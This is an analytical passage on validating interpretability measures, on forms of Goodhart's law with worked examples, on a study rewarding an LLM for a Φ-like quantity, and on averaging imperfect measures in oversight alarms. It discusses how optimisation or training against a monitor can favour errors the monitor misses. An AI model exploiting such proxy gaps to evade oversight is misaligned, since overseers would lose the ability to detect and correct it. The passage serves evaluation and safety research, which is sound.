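Since 2025, researchers have proposed several validation standards that overlap with these tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that researchers state the target, report uncertainty and compare results with randomised models. It also recommends that they check whether the evidence singles out one explanation and, if several fit equally well, report them all.

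*Understanding AI from the Inside* proposes scoring every method on five dimensions:

- whether its scores match the effects of interventions
- how much of the behaviour it explains
- whether results are stable across random seeds, settings and paraphrased inputs
- whether the identified components are necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour
- whether the explanation helps people predict or repair the model

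The survey's protocol also requires baselines and a report of failures. It sets no pass marks, and acknowledges that thresholds will need calibration.

Mahale sets a pass mark for the technical documentation that the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems. At least 80% of reasonable settings must produce the same statement, and stricter tolerances require a higher share. In the GPT-2 study, only 41% of settings produced the most common statement. Even when the statement was simplified to two possible versions, the share reached only 73%. The criterion tests only whether the settings agree, so a method that always gave the same wrong answer would pass. It is therefore useful only alongside a check against known answers or an independent outcome.

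*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) judged four families of interpretability methods on whether their claims are falsifiable, reproducible and able to predict behaviour, and found that none met all three criteria. These are the paper's judgements rather than measurements, but Mahale's results support the concern about reproducibility.

### When people optimise the measure

Most of these tests use systems that nobody has selected for their scores. Once developers choose or train models to score well, a measure that passed may stop tracking its target. This is known as Goodhart's law. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises four forms that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished:

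- **Regressional:** The proxy contains error, so selecting high scores also selects large errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone.
- **Extremal:** Optimisation produces systems outside the range in which the proxy tracked the target.
- **Causal:** Changing the proxy does not change the target. For example, adding random noise to a network makes its activity harder to compress without integrating it.
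- **Adversarial:** Someone manipulates the proxy on purpose.

The regressional form of Goodhart's law is mild if the errors follow a normal distribution. Suppose the proxy is the target plus an independent normal error, and their correlation is 0.813, as in the alarm example. The expected target value then rises by 0.813² = 0.66 for each unit of the proxy, so about a third of any apparent improvement is error. The correlation among the highest scorers falls towards zero, but selecting higher scores still raises the expected target. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) call this case benign in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*.

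Rare large errors are much more harmful. Suppose 1,000 versions of a model have target values spread evenly from 0 to 1. The proxy is exact for 999 of them and 3 units too high for one version chosen at random. On average, the Pearson correlation is about 0.95 and the Spearman correlation 0.998. But the version with the highest score is always the one with the error, so a developer who picked it would get an expected target value of 0.5, the same as choosing at random.

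*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) analyses errors with heavy tails, meaning that very large errors are rare but not negligible. With such errors, selecting harder on a measure may stop helping the target (weak Goodhart) or make it worse (strong Goodhart). As a rough guide, the paper suggests that selecting a smaller share of cases than √(1/r² − 1) can be harmful, where r is the correlation between the measure and the target. That share is 14% for a correlation of 0.99, and selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

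The relation between the error and the target also matters. Majka and El-Mhamdi constructed a case in which large errors are most common where the target is low. In this case, as the proxy score rises, the expected target value falls towards zero, its lowest possible value.

Evidence from language models is mixed. Developers often train these models with a reward model, which predicts how people would rate an answer. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) measured the tails of such rewards and found no sign that they were heavy. But *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) reports that a reference reward, used in place of the true one, did not keep rising as the proxy reward rose. Independent normal errors cannot produce that result, so another form of Goodhart's law or a different kind of error must have contributed. Training a model against a monitor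 may also favour whatever the monitor fails to detect.

### A language model rewarded for a relative of Φ

In *Toward IIT-Inspired Consciousness in LLMs*, Akbari, Sameti and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to score well on a quantity inspired by Φ. They reduced the model's internal representation of each token to a few on-off units, treated successive tokens as transitions between states, and estimated a transition probability matrix from them. Computing Φ itself was feasible only for up to three units, and preliminary training with it as the reward showed no clear benefit, so they used intrinsic information instead. This quantity is high when the present state strongly determines the states before and after it.

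Intrinsic information omits the step that compares the system with its separated parts, so it does not measure integration. For two noiseless bits that each copy themselves, the next state has a probability of 1 given the present state and an average probability of 1/4. The intrinsic information is therefore 1 × log₂ 4 = 2 bits, and the same calculation for the previous state also gives 2 bits. Two bits that copy each other have the same values, but φs is zero for the bits that copy themselves and, under the 2023 definition, positive for the bits that copy each other.

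Akbari and colleagues added this reward to an ordinary reward for correct answers and trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics problems. The table gives the average length of the model's answers and its accuracy on three tests, of which only MATH-500 resembles the training problems.

| Training | MATH-500 | Countdown | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,831 tokens, 89% | 1,189 tokens, 30% | 5,753 tokens, 17% |
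| Accuracy reward only | 2,930 tokens, 90% | 2,283 tokens, 37% | 5,172 tokens, 40% |
| Both rewards, 4 units | 2,248 tokens, 89% | 1,078 tokens, 35% | 3,988 tokens, 23% |
| Both rewards, 5 units | 2,059 tokens, 89% | 1,068 tokens, 30% | 4,846 tokens, 23% |

Answers became up to 31% shorter than the untrained model's. Accuracy rose on some tests, but on GPQA it rose much less than with the accuracy reward alone. The model's output also became more predictable. Akbari and colleagues say that the trained models have improved cause-effect power, but they don't report Φ for these models or how much intrinsic information rose. They could have compared the two quantities on the same answers with three units, where both are computable. Without such a check, the experiment shows that the reward changed the model's behaviour but not that it raised Φ.

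Sampling error may explain part of the effect on length. Suppose two states are equally likely to follow a given state. If that state occurs only once in the data, the estimated probability of whichever state followed it is 1 instead of 1/2, so the text looks more deterministic than it is. This happens more often in short answers. In preliminary tests, answers became about 60% shorter when each had its own transition matrix, about 30% shorter when all answers to a prompt shared one, and 5% longer when a whole batch shared one. This pattern fits the explanation, although the reward is summed over tokens, which should favour longer answers. The sample-size test could settle this by calculating the reward from the same number of tokens for every answer.

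### Combining imperfect measures

One argument for using imperfect measures is that they can be combined with others. *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends interpretability as one layer of defence alongside behavioural tests and other safeguards. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) supports the argument statistically with the example of surveys, in which asking many questions about the same thing can compensate for errors in each answer.

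Averaging several measures works if their errors are sufficiently independent. Suppose an overseer averages four measures, each with the Pearson correlation of 0.813 from the alarm example. If their errors are independent, the average has a correlation of 0.94 with the target, and an alarm on the top 1% catches 64% of the most dangerous cases instead of 39%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5 with one another, the average has a correlation of only 0.87 with the target, and the alarm catches 48%. Adding more measures with equally correlated errors would not raise the correlation above 0.89.

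Measures of integrated information that all start from the same total information are unlikely to have independent errors. A probe, a behavioural test and an intervention on the model's components have less in common, so combining them is more promising. But the overseer must show that each one is informative, estimate how strongly their errors are related, and choose the rule for combining them before seeing the results. An alarm that sounds when any one of the measures is high will catch more dangerous cases than one measure alone, but will also produce more false alarms.

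Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest that combining proxies could also reduce Goodhart effects, but leave this to future work. Averaging does not remove errors that all the measures share, and training on the average would favour those errors. Developers should therefore keep at least one validated measure out of both training and model selection, and use it to check whether the others still track the target.
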